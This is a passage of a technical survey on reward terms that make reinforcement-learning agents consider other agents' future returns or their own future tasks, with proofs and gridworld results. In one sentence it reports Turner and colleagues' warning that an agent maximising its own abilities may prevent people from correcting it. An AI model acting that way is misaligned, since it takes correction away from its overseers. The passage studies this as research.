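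With the initial state as the baseline, the third version can also reward the robot for resisting natural processes. If food is spoiling and the robot can save it, the robot gets more reward for doing so, up to the value the others had at the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) presents a later method that also averages only the negative changes across several value functions, but uses the stepwise baseline instead of the initial state.

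### A separate coefficient for each agent

So far, one weight $\alpha_2$ covers everybody. To treat agents differently, Alamdari and colleagues number them from 1 to $n$, with the acting agent as number 1, and give each agent $i$ its own coefficient $\alpha_i$ and its own set of possible value functions $V^{(i)}_1, V^{(i)}_2, \dots$ On reaching a terminal state, the acting agent receives

$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

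Here $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that $V^{(i)}_j$ is agent $i$'s real value function. The inner sum averages over one agent's possible value functions, and the outer sum adds these averages across agents. The outer sum includes the acting agent, so $\alpha_1$ applies to its own future return as well as to its present task.

In the corridor, coefficients of 1 for Ana, Ben and Chloe have the same effect as $\alpha_2 = 3$ in the earlier formula, which divided the weight among the three. If we keep Ana's and Ben's coefficients at 1 and raise Chloe's, the robot leaves the trolley near Ana and Ben until her coefficient reaches 2. At 2, all three places score −20, and above 2 the robot puts the trolley back near Chloe.

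Once the formula distinguishes agents, the designer can also aim for fairness between them. In the 2021 paper, one version replaces the outer sum with a minimum, so that the acting agent maximises the weighted return of whoever is worst off:

$$\min_i\, \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

This follows the maximin principle, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls and which judges a society by the welfare of its worst-off member. Unlike the worst-case version above, it first averages over what each agent may want, so an unlikely wish no longer decides the outcome. The coefficients must be chosen with the sign of the returns in mind. If returns are negative, as in the corridor, a larger coefficient lowers an agent's weighted return, so taking the minimum is more likely to protect that agent. If returns are positive, it has the opposite effect.

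The generalised Gini function lies between the plain sum and the minimum. It includes everyone's expected return but gives larger coefficients to the lower ones. Alamdari and colleagues suggested it in 2024. They also applied the coefficients to subgroups and proposed that a voting method could combine the value functions within each subgroup.

The formula does not ensure that the coefficients are fair. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique can make unfair treatment systematic. Even a coefficient chosen with good intentions can harm a third party. In one of their experiments, a high weight on one agent's garden led the acting agent to build a fence that lengthened another agent's route.

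### Counting the skills that others can still use

Another version of the reward depends on what others are still able to start doing. It uses options, a concept from reinforcement learning for a reusable piece of behaviour, such as fetching a package. An option consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and an initiation set $I$, which contains the states from which an agent can begin it. The acting agent needs only the initiation sets and a probability $P(I)$ that somebody will try to use the corresponding option next. In place of $\gamma\alpha_2 F$, it then receives

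$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_{I \in \mathcal{O}} P(I)\, \mathbb{1}_I(s')$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the collection of initiation sets and $\mathbb{1}_I(s')$ equals 1 if the option can start in $s'$ and 0 if it can't. If all the options are equally likely, the reward is proportional to the number that others can still start. If $\mathcal{O}$ contains only options that were available at the beginning, the agent earns nothing for creating new ones, which brings this version closer to the idea of avoiding side effects.

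This version does not measure inconvenience. In the corridor, Ana, Ben and Chloe can fetch the trolley from any of the three places, so the robot would earn the same reward for each. To make the reward reflect inconvenience again, Alamdari and colleagues suggest multiplying each term by the value that the option would have from $s'$. They also mention negative weights for options that the acting agent should prevent, such as a deer eating the plants in a vegetable garden, which the agent might keep out with a fence.

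They demonstrated the skills version in a gridworld with a locked mail room. The acting agent has to fetch the only key, collect a package and put the key in one of three places, and it loses 1 at every step. Five other agents may want a package later, and each is equally likely to try. Two of them can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the Common Area. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the acting agent learned to leave the key in the following places:

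| Weight $\alpha_2$ | Place of the key | Others who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common Area | 100% |

Alamdari and colleagues interpret $\alpha_2$ as a budget, the amount of reward the agent will give up so that somebody can use an option. With a weight of 1, choosing Room 2 over Room 1 would add only 0.4 to the agent's reward, which is less than it loses by taking a single step. The task requires the agent to put the key somewhere, and Room 1 is the nearest place, so an agent that gave no weight to others would also have chosen it. With a weight of 5, choosing Room 2 adds 2, so if the agent learned the best policy, Room 2 is at most two steps further away than Room 1.

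The Common Area adds only the fifth agent, who cannot enter either room. Including this agent adds 1 to the reward when the weight is 5 and 5 when the weight is 25. An agent with no other access therefore counts for one fifth of the total, and the designer has to raise the weight for everyone before the acting agent will go the extra distance.

### When more weight on others makes the pair worse off

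Alamdari and colleagues examined the effect of the weight more closely in Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by Minecraft. Two agents enter one after the other, and each has to make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and the key to the factory. There is only one key, and an agent can return it to one of two storage places or leave with it. If the first agent keeps the key, the second cannot enter the factory.

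In the 2021 paper, every step reduces an agent's reward by 1, and neither agent can leave before making its box. The first agent can also carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory for its successor, but leaving the wood there reduces its own reward by another 12. Alamdari and colleagues used the expected-return version and trained the first agent with 700 values of $\alpha_2$, from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. The second agent's objective included only its own reward.

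With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the first agent left with the key. With a small positive $\alpha_2$, it returned the key on its way out, losing little or no reward, and the second agent could make its box. A small weight is enough because the second agent is stuck without the key and loses 1 at every step, which soon adds up to far more than the first agent saves by keeping the key.

With higher weights, the first agent started to make sacrifices. It left the key close to the door where the next agent would come in, and it eventually carried the extra materials to the factory. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues describe this as a large loss to the first agent for a small benefit to the second in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the same work. The average reward of the two agents fell.

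This follows from the formula, which makes the acting agent's total reward the sum of both agents' returns when there is no discounting and $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$. The best policy for this reward maximises that sum, so no other weight can lead to a higher one, although nearby weights may lead to the same behaviour. When $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the agent will give up more than one point of its own to gain the other agent one point. Suppose the first agent loses 14 points by carrying the materials and saves the second agent 5. It will carry them once $\alpha_2$ is above 14/5, or 2.8, and the average of the two returns then falls by 4.5.

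How far the average falls depends on which favours are available. Alamdari and colleagues gave one favour a large penalty by deducting 12 points for the extra wood. If every possible favour had spared the second agent a larger penalty than it gave the first, a weight above 1 would not have lowered the average. The argument also depends on a point of reward being worth the same to both agents.

A designer who changes the version of $F$ has to choose the weight again, as the corridor shows. Suppose now that the trolley is near Chloe when the robot finishes, and that the robot loses 1 for every step it pushes the trolley. Each step towards Ana and Ben raises each of their returns by 1 and lowers Chloe's by 1, so the expected return rises by 1/3. Pushing is worthwhile only if $\alpha_2$ is above 3, and the robot then goes all the way to Ana and Ben's end. In the worst-case version, each step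 as far as the middle raises the minimum return by 1, so any weight above 1 is enough.

### The incentive never to finish

In Craft-World, the second agent's return is always negative because it receives a reward of -1 at every step. The first agent is therefore penalized at the final state, however considerate it has been, and can avoid the penalty by never finishing. The basic future-task reward does not have this problem because its tasks give a reward of 1 or 0, so their values cannot be negative.

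Suppose a kitchen robot needs one more step to finish, and the next student, who cannot start until it has finished, can expect a return of −20. Let $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 1$, with no discounting. If the robot receives a reward of 10 for finishing and no penalty for its steps, it gets 10 − 20 = −10 for finishing and 0 for standing in the kitchen forever. It will therefore stand there, and the student will never cook.

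A cost for each step helps, but discounting can cancel the effect. Suppose that each step costs 1, that there is no reward for finishing, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Finishing now yields $-1 + 0.9 \cdot (-20) = -19$. Waiting forever yields $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = -10$, so the robot still prefers to wait. If the student's return is $V < 0$, waiting forever is better whenever

$$\alpha_2\, |V| > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

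With $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 10, so the robot never finishes if $\alpha_2$ is above 0.5. Putting more weight on the student's interests gives the robot more reason to keep her waiting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side is 100, and the robot finishes even at $\alpha_2 = 1$.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the problem disappears under three conditions:

- there is no discounting, so $\gamma = 1$;
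- the acting agent's own reward $r_1$ is negative at every step;
- there is a terminating policy, meaning one that eventually reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from any starting point.

Under these conditions, any optimal policy for the reward with the expected-return term also terminates with probability 1. Suppose an optimal policy did not. Then from some state the agent would have a positive chance of going on forever. Because it receives a negative reward at every step, its expected return from that state would be $-\infty$. A terminating policy has a finite expected return from every state, because the agent takes a finite number of steps on average and then receives one finite reward. The terminating policy would be better, so the other policy could not have been optimal.

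The argument assumes only that the final reward is finite, not how it is calculated, so it also works for the worst-case and losses-only versions. It does require $\alpha_1$ to be positive, because an agent that ignores its own reward loses nothing by waiting.

The proposition and its proof follow a result in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) about agents that have to reach a goal. In that result, the agent gets no extra reward for reaching the goal, so the best policy is also the shortest route there. When the agent is also rewarded for the others' return, it still reaches the goal but may take a longer route to benefit them.

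The conditions exclude many ordinary situations. A robot that can fall down the stairs and get stuck has no policy that terminates from every state. Designers also commonly use a discount factor below 1, and Illanes and colleagues warn that an agent with only negative rewards may then prefer a small penalty forever to a large one for reaching its goal. They add that the same can happen without discounting if the agent has a limited number of steps. Suppose the kitchen robot has 15 steps left before its run ends. Its total reward is −15 if it lets the time run out and −21 if it finishes.

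*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) avoids the problem through its model of the world. The robot has no task reward and forms no beliefs about which goals humans actually have. The robot's objective combines a measure of humans' power at all future points in time. The model is finite and acyclic, so no state can occur twice and every course of action must end in a terminal state. A robot that can stand still in an unchanging room fits this model only if the state includes a clock that eventually runs out.

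## When preserving one's own options also protects others

The future-task reward (Krakovna et al.) and the expected-return reward (Alamdari et al.) both give the acting agent more reward for states with higher value. Without discounting, the two formulas differ only in whose value functions they average. Protecting one's own future tasks is then a special case of protecting others' future return, in which the only "other" is the agent itself.

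### One formula, two sets of value functions

With $\gamma = 1$, the factor $D$ in the future-task reward is 0 in every non-terminal state, because $1-\gamma = 0$. While it works, the agent therefore receives only its task reward $r_1$. When it finishes in state $s'$, it receives

$$r_1(s,a,s') + \beta \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s')$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$ and $V_i^*$ is the best value that the acting agent itself could achieve on it. At the same moment, the reward of Alamdari and colleagues is

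$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

The two are equal if $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = \beta$, and

$$P(V) = \sum_{i:\, V_i^* = V} F(i)$$

This last condition adds up the probabilities of all tasks that share a value function. For example, a robot might be able to move the salt back and forth between the shelf and the table. If time doesn't matter, a goal with the salt on the shelf has the same value from every state as an otherwise identical goal with the salt on the table. The two goals therefore share a value function, and their probabilities are added together.

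Alamdari and colleagues had already pointed out this special case in 2021. Every undiscounted future-task reward is also a considerate reward, but the converse does not hold, because a considerate reward may contain the value functions of people whose abilities differ from the agent's or who act less than optimally.

The version with a separate coefficient for each agent leads to the same result. If the acting agent's coefficient is 1 and everyone else's is 0, the reward is the agent's task reward plus its own expected future return, which is the future-task reward with $\beta = 1$. The weight $\beta$ cannot take another value here because a single coefficient applies to both the agent's present task and its future return.

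The loss-only versions also match in a deterministic world, where both use a task's value in the final state or the reference state, whichever is smaller. If the future-task method also uses the initial state as its reference state, the two rewards are equal under the same conditions as before.

If the environment is not deterministic, the smaller of the two values can differ from the expected future-task reward. Suppose an agent has a probability of 1/2 of reaching a goal from its own state and, independently, 1/2 from the reference state. The smaller value is 1/2, but the future-task method gives a reward only if both the agent and its hypothetical reference agent reach the goal, which has a probability of 1/4.

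### Where the match breaks down

Krakovna and colleagues assume a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so the equality holds only at a value they exclude. Their exact agents used 0.99 and their neural-network agents 0.95. To see how much this matters, let $v(s)$ be the average value of the future tasks from state $s$. An agent that finishes after $T$ steps collects a total auxiliary reward of

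$$\beta\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\, v(s_k) + \gamma^T v(s_T)\right]$$

The weights in the brackets add up to 1, so this is $\beta$ times a weighted average over all the states on the way. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final state has 82% of the weight in a task of 20 steps and 37% in a task of 100 steps. The discounted considerate reward contains only the final state's term, $\gamma^T \alpha_2 v(s_T)$, so the two are close for short tasks and differ more for long ones.

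Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes this difference but also changes what a future task measures. Krakovna and colleagues prove in an appendix to their 2018 paper that as the discount factor approaches 1, the value of a reach-the-goal task approaches the highest probability of ever reaching the goal. This is because $\gamma^N$ approaches 1 for any finite number of steps $N$ and is 0 if the agent never arrives. In a deterministic world, every task is then worth either 1 or 0, so a robot that leaves the salt at the far end of the building loses no value as long as it can still fetch the salt.

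This insensitivity has one advantage. In the 2018 experiment with a vase on a conveyor belt, the undiscounted relative-reachability agent that counted only losses rescued the vase and did not put it back. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so it carried no penalty and the agent had no reason to undo it.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the insensitivity by using different tasks. In their kitchen, every action costs 1, so a value function counts steps even without discounting. Their Krakovna-style comparison method uses the same step-counting values and has no reference state. It is therefore their own reward computed with the robot's abilities, and its results are only indirect evidence about the method Krakovna and colleagues tested.

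The reference states differ too. Alamdari and colleagues use the initial state instead of the state that the baseline policy would have produced, and leave other choices to future work. The two states are identical if the baseline is to do nothing and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Otherwise, the choice can determine the agent's behaviour. The 2018 paper has a version of the sushi restaurant in which the agent needs no extra steps to leave the dish alone. A relative-reachability agent with the initial state as its reference still took the dish off the belt and scored 0, where 1 is the best performance. Agents that used an inaction baseline scored close to 1.

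### Whether the agent's future tasks cover other people's

The equality above is between formulas, so it does not guarantee that an agent with its own value functions will protect anyone else. Neither paper gives the conditions for such a guarantee, but they follow from the papers' definitions, as shown below.

Let the loss on task $i$ be the fall in its value below the reference state:

$$L_i(s) = \max\left(0,\, V_i(s') - V_i(s)\right)$$

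Here $s$ is the state the agent leaves behind and $s'$ is now the reference state. As with relative reachability, penalising this loss has the same effect as rewarding the minimum.

Suppose first that the others can do every task exactly as well as the acting agent, so that both suffer the same losses. They may still want different things. Let $P(i)$ be the probability that the others will want task $i$, and suppose that the agent's prior gives every task at least $c$ times that weight, so $F(i) \ge c\,P(i)$. Then

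$$\sum_i P(i)\, L_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{c} \sum_i F(i)\, L_i$$

Others' expected loss is at most $1/c$ times the agent's own. The argument works only if losses are never negative. If gains could offset losses, the agent might ruin a task that someone needs and make up for it by improving one that nobody wants.

With a uniform prior and a room with one vase, the vase is whole in half of all possible goal states. If the next person is certain to want one of these states, and each is equally likely, then $c = 1/2$. If the agent breaks the vase, it loses about 0.5 on average and the person loses about 1, so the bound is exact here.

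Coverage can be much worse. Suppose a trolley can stand in any of 100 places, and the robot permanently blocks the one place where Chloe needs it. With a uniform prior, the robot loses about 0.01 and Chloe loses about 1, so the robot has hardly any reason to avoid the damage, even though it is irreversible.

The bound also shows how the weight $\beta$ can make up for poor coverage. Suppose the agent could complete its task without causing any loss by giving up $d$ of its task reward. Without discounting, it will choose a harmful way only if its own expected loss is at most $d/\beta$. The others' expected loss is then at most

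$$\frac{d}{c\,\beta}$$

With $d = 1$, $c = 1/2$ and $\beta = 10$, the guaranteed bound on the loss is 0.2, where 1 means losing a task completely. With $c = 1/100$, the same bound would require $\beta = 500$, and at that weight the agent may no longer do its own task.

If the prior assigns zero probability to something that others want, $c$ is 0 and no weight is high enough to protect it. A uniform prior over all states avoids this problem in theory, but an agent that learns may still have it. Krakovna and colleagues trained their neural network on goals from a store of 100 states that the agent had already encountered, so the network's estimates are likely to be least reliable for places where only other people go.

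Learning the weights from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, would raise $c$ if the learned weights were right, but wrong ones could leave out a task. A designer could instead give half the total weight to the learned estimate and spread the other half evenly across all tasks. Then $c$ would be at least 1/2 if the estimate were right, and a task missing from the estimate would still have half the weight it would get from an even split.

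The same reasoning applies beyond the future-task method. The 2018 paper writes relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as members of one family:

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\left(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\right)$$

Coverage depends on the weights $w_x$. Relative reachability uses $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, as in the loss above. Attainable utility preservation uses $f(d) = |d|$, which also penalises improvements. Since $|d|$ is never smaller than $\max(d, 0)$, the bound holds for this method as well. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* belongs to the same family. It learns its values in imagined situations, so how well it protects others also depends on whether those situations include what others need.

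### Whether the losses move together

Now suppose that the others want the same tasks but differ in ability. Let $V_i^A$ be the acting agent's value for task $i$ and $V_i^O$ the value for someone else. If the two differ by at most $e$ in both the final state and the reference state, then

$$\left|L_i^A - L_i^O\right| \le 2e$$

The fall in value is a difference between two states, and each state can contribute an error of at most $e$, so the agent's fall and the other person's fall differ by at most $2e$. Replacing negative falls by 0 cannot increase this gap. The gap can reach $2e$. With $e = 0.1$, for example, the agent's value might stay at 0.9 while the other person's falls from 1 to 0.8, a gap of 0.2.

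Combining this with coverage gives

$$\sum_i P(i)\, L_i^O \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_i F(i)\, L_i^A + 2e$$

The term $2e$ does not shrink as the weight $\beta$ rises. A higher weight makes the agent more careful about its own losses but has no effect on losses that only other people suffer.

The bound is often too pessimistic because it depends on the size of the difference in ability, while the losses differ only if that difference changes between states. Suppose every action costs 1 and a student always needs three more steps than the robot. Her value is 3 lower in both states, so her losses equal the robot's, but the bound allows them to differ by up to 6. If she is twice as slow at everything, her losses are twice the robot's. The robot's reward still favours the right actions, and the designer can double its weight to match her losses.

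With discounting, a constant delay of three steps multiplies her values by $\gamma^3$. If $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.97, so her losses are 3% smaller than the robot's. More generally, if her loss on every task is at most $m$ times the robot's, her expected loss is at most $m/c$ times the robot's. The self-regarding term therefore protects people who are much slower or weaker than the agent, provided that whatever hinders them also hinders the agent. The salad task in the kitchen experiments of Alamdari and colleagues met this condition. The robot and the next cook had equal abilities, and both methods led the robot to close the fridge.

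### When the agent itself will carry out someone else's goal

The agent and the other person cannot differ in ability if the other person only gives instructions. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the designer's only role is to reveal the true objective after a delay, and the agent then pursues it. One of their examples is an Uber driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting near many likely customers.

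Preserving the driver's options helps the customers because the driver will do the driving. In the terms used above, $e$ is 0, and $c$ is 1 if the agent's distribution over objectives matches the designer's real uncertainty. An agent's options don't protect people in this way if they have to act for themselves in the same environment. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own abilities there may prevent people from correcting it.

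Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in this setting, using two small gridworlds. Each agent acted for ten steps on an incomplete reward. Its score included the best return it could still achieve after those steps on an objective it had not seen. The penalty used 20 random reward functions, and the unseen objectives included 1,000 others of the same kind. Because the agent's abilities did not change, the experiment tests only coverage.

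In the first gridworld, the agent could permanently push a box into a corner. The agent with the penalty did better than one without it on 780 of the 1,000 objectives, with an average advantage of 15.59. In the second gridworld, a person paced back and forth and the agent could bump into them. The penalty helped on only 493 objectives there, and the median difference was −0.03. Turner and colleagues could not explain why the results differed.

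They also used an objective that gave a reward of 1 for being at the goal and deducted 2 for the side effect. On this objective, the penalised agent's advantage was 472 in the first gridworld and 495 in the second. The penalty based on twenty random goals thus protected an objective that was not among them. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because, as Turner and colleagues say, the method's designers built it to pass these particular tests.

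### Irreversible loss and inconvenience

Even with good coverage and equal ability, the future-task reward protects people against some kinds of loss more than others. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the prior is uniform, and goals are only a few steps away. If the agent breaks the only vase in the room, half of all goal states become unreachable. Each was worth almost 1, so the average loss is about 0.5 and the agent's reward falls by about $0.5\beta$.

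Krakovna and colleagues worked through a similar case in 2018, in a world containing only two vases, with four possible states. After the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both vases whole, whose reachability was 1, or the state with only the second one broken, whose reachability was $\gamma$. The other two states are now one step closer, but the measure ignores gains. The average loss is $(1+\gamma)/4$, or 0.4975 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

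The agent might instead leave open a drawer that it could close in one step. Half of all goals require the drawer to be closed, and each of these is now one step further away, so a goal that was worth 1 is now worth 0.99. The average loss across all goals is 0.005, so the agent's reward falls by $0.005\beta$, a hundredth of the penalty for the vase.

If a change takes $k$ steps to undo and affects half of all goals, the average loss is $(1-\gamma^k)/2$:

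| Steps to undo the change | $\gamma = 0.95$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change has to take about 69 steps to undo before it counts half as much as a permanent one.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for a task it could finish almost at once, and $\beta = 1$. Breaking the vase would lower its total by 0.5, so it would accept a detour of up to about 68 steps to avoid doing so. Closing the drawer would add only 0.005, while the extra step would delay the reward and lower the total by 0.01. The agent therefore leaves the drawer open, and the next person has to close it.

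Raising $\beta$ above 2 would make the agent close the drawer. This works if the task requires no irreversible change. But if the task requires an irreversible change that puts half of all goals out of reach, making that change lowers the agent's return by $0.5\beta$, which is more than the task is worth when $\beta$ is above 2. So no value of $\beta$ makes the agent both do such a task and take an extra step to save others one step. The discount factor doesn't affect this result, because it scales the value of the agent's time and the next person's time equally.

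The relative-reachability penalty of 2018 has a separate discount factor for reachability, which gives the designer more freedom. If this factor is 0.9 and the task's discount factor stays at 0.99, the penalty for leaving the drawer open is $0.05\beta$, and any weight above 0.2 makes the agent close it. But distant goals then count for very little. One that is 50 steps away is worth only 0.005, so the agent would receive almost no penalty for making it unreachable forever.

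## When agents differ in ability, position or wants

Alamdari and colleagues built small simulated environments in which some losses affect only other agents. The next agent has an allergy, has trouble reaching a high shelf, enters through a different door, or minds something that the acting agent does not.

### Four meals in a shared kitchen

Their main comparison takes place in a kitchen. One agent prepares a meal with ingredients from the fridge or the shelves, and then a second agent comes in to cook. Every action costs 1. Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent with three different rewards:

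- the task reward alone;
- the task reward plus the next agent's expected return, with both caring coefficients set to 1;
- a "Krakovna-style" reward, which uses the same formula but values the final state as if the first agent had to do the next agent's task itself.

They did this in four scenarios:

- **Salad.** This is the open-fridge example, with two agents who have the same abilities.
- **Peanut.** Preparing the first meal contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for a cook without allergies, but the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps.
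- **Salt.** The next agent cannot do its task unless the salt shaker is back on the shelves. The first agent is tall and can use any shelf. The next agent is shorter and takes longer to get the salt from the top one.
- **Cookies.** The next agent wants to bake. Preheating the oven takes two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. The first agent does not need the oven at all.

To measure the effects, Alamdari and colleagues counted the steps each agent took and subtracted the steps it would have taken from the initial state without considering anyone else. For the first agent, this step difference is the extra effort it spent. For the next agent, a positive number is a delay, a negative number is time saved, and ∞ means that the task had become impossible. Each cell below gives the first agent's step difference and then the next agent's:

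| Reward of the first agent | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Krakovna-style | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next agent's expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

With the task reward alone, the first agent made the next meal impossible in three of the four kitchens. Both auxiliary terms prevented this in Salad, and both led the first agent to preheat the oven in Cookies. Turning the oven on takes the first agent one step and saves the next cook two, so any weight above 1/2 is enough.

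The terms led to different results in Peanut and Salt, where the agents' abilities differ. Over all four kitchens, the agent with the other-regarding term took five extra steps and the Krakovna-style agent took four. The difference was one step in Peanut, without which the allergic cook could not make a meal.

The first agent knew about the allergy for certain, so these results show only which behaviour each reward favours when the agent has perfect information.

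### Indifference in Salt and saved effort in Peanut

In Salt, the Krakovna-style agent has a good reason to put the shaker back, because it could not do the next task without salt. It has no reason to prefer the top shelf or the lower one, because using either takes one step now and it could take the salt from either just as quickly later. The choice therefore depends on chance details of training. Alamdari and colleagues say only that the agent "may" use the top shelf, and the table shows the result when it does. In another training run, the same reward could lead the agent to use the lower shelf, giving a step difference of 0 for the next cook.

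Including the shorter cook's return in the agent's reward, with a weight of just 0.01, would break the tie in favor of the lower shelf, because the agent itself does equally well with either shelf. Raising the weight on the agent's own future would leave the tie in place, because it raises the score of both shelves equally.

The Peanut failure is harder to fix. The Krakovna-style agent cleans for one step, which is all it needs to be able to cook again. Disinfecting would take a second step, with a penalty of 1, and would add nothing to the value of the agent's own future tasks. The agent therefore never disinfects, however much weight it gives to those tasks.

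The weight on the other cook's return now has to be high enough to justify the extra step. Even a tiny weight is enough here, as in the Craft-World experiment, because the other cook would otherwise be stuck, like the agent without a key. If the contamination only delayed her by three steps, the weight would have to be above 1/3.

The same problem arises outside the kitchen when robots have different bodies. Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Leave It Better Than Found*, studied pairs of robots that use a space one after the other. In a test with real robots, the leader has to move a table to clean beneath it, and the follower then has to cross the room but cannot move the table. In a simulated warehouse, the leader drops an object in one of three areas, and in one version the follower cannot pick it up from the middle area.

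The leader's objective has the same structure as the expected-return reward. The two robots have never trained together, so the follower gives the leader its value function to use in planning. Compared with a leader that ignored the follower, this raised the follower's success rate by 27.9 percentage points on average and by 48.5 points in the most constrained scenario. In the ordinary warehouse, where the follower can use all three areas, its success rate was already close to the maximum, so planning with the value function helped little.

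Gomez Andreu and colleagues did not test a leader that considered its own future tasks, but we can infer that such a leader would have little or no reason to put the table elsewhere. It can push the table aside at any time, so it loses at most a few steps if the table blocks the path. The experiments are good evidence that information about the follower helps, but they do not measure how much of that benefit a term for the leader's own future tasks would have provided.

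### A contrary pull towards the agent's own door

In the kitchen, the Krakovna-style agent at worst gains nothing by doing what the next cook needs. In other settings, it can gain by doing the opposite. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with six agents that share a doll. Each agent enters the gridworld through its own door, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere for the others and exits through the same door. All six have the same goal and receive a reward of −1 for every step. Agent 1 is the acting agent, and its auxiliary term has a weight of 10.

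| Reward of agent 1 | Where it leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Nowhere, since it takes the doll with it |
| Expected return | As close as possible to the majority of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Losses only | In its original place, because moving it would harm agent 6 |
| Krakovna-style | At agent 1's own door |

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report the same five outcomes with a weight of 5, so they do not depend on one particular setting.

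The Krakovna-style agent has to walk back to its own door anyway, and it would come in there again on its next visit. It brings the doll along to save itself a walk later. Suppose, with invented distances, that the doll lies on a straight line between two doors, six steps from agent 1's and two steps from agent 6's. If agent 1 takes the doll to its own door, its next walk to the doll is six steps shorter and agent 6's is six steps longer. With a weight of 10, agent 1 gains 60.

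A higher weight on the agent's own future makes this worse, because it increases the reward for taking the doll away. Agent 1 would leave the doll in place only if agent 6's return had a weight above 10, because agent 6 loses a step for each step agent 1 gains.

These two agents differ only in position, since they walk equally well and want the same thing. A designer could therefore correct the term without knowing anything about the other agents' abilities, by computing agent 1's value from each of the six doors and averaging the results. Because all six agents have the same goal and move in the same way, this average would equal their expected return, and agent 1 would leave the doll near the majority.

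This correction would not help the allergic cook. Even if the Krakovna-style agent entered the kitchen through her door, it could still cook among the traces of peanut.

### When the harm depends on what somebody wants

In another gridworld, three agents walk one after another from the same starting point to the same exit. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path. In their 2024 account of the experiment, Alamdari and colleagues call this agent Alice and agent 3 Bob. Every step costs the walker 1, and Alice loses 20 if someone walks through her flowers. The acting agent gives itself and Bob a coefficient of 1. Its behaviour depends on Alice's coefficient:

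- At 0, it takes the shortest path, through the flowers.
- At 1, it walks around the garden.
- At 10, it builds a fence, even though this costs it 50. The fence protects the flowers from everyone, so Bob has to take the longer path too.

The acting agent does not need the fence to keep itself off the flowers, as it can simply walk around them. The benefit of the fence must come from keeping others out. Assume that Bob would otherwise cross the garden once and that the way around is four steps longer. The fence then spares Alice 20, costs the acting agent 50 and costs Bob 4. The three of them together are 34 worse off, but the acting agent still builds it if

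$$20\,\alpha_2 > 50 + 4\,\alpha_3$$

where $\alpha_2$ is Alice's coefficient and $\alpha_3$ is Bob's. With $\alpha_3 = 1$, this happens as soon as $\alpha_2$ is above 2.7. At $\alpha_2 = 10$, Bob's coefficient would have to exceed 37.5 to prevent the fence. An other-regarding term can therefore harm one person for the sake of another even when it includes both of them and the designer has given it the right value functions.

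*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds for measuring such harm to third parties. An assistant helps a user while a bystander pursues its own goals in the same grid. After training, the experimenters measure how far the assistant has reduced the bystander's empowerment, meaning its ability to influence what happens around it. The assistant's objective never includes the bystander, which amounts to giving the bystander a coefficient of 0. Bob's case shows that even a coefficient equal to the acting agent's own may not protect him when somebody else's is much higher.

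Alamdari and colleagues did not test the Krakovna-style reward in the garden, but an acting agent that considers only its own future walks to the exit would go through the flowers. That route is quicker today and makes no difference to those later walks, so the agent would save itself the effort of going around, as it did in Peanut. This time the agents differ in what they want. Even if the acting agent had the same body as Alice and started from the same square, it would still trample the flowers because it does not share her dislike of the damage.

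The broader set of tasks in the original future-task method would offer some protection. If the flowers never recovered, many possible goal states would be out of reach, and the agent would lose future-task reward as it does when it breaks a vase. But Alice's penalty depends on whether someone walked through her garden. If the flowers stood up again overnight, the agent would lose no future-task reward, yet she might still be upset. A term based on her value in the final state can include this penalty only if the state's description records that someone crossed the garden.

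### Whether the comparison is fair to the future-task method

Unlike the method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, the Krakovna-style reward has no reference state, as Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. It also uses the tasks that the other agents will actually have instead of all possible goal states. This choice of tasks partly favours the Krakovna-style agent. In Cookies, for example, the agent preheats the oven because it knows that the next task is baking.

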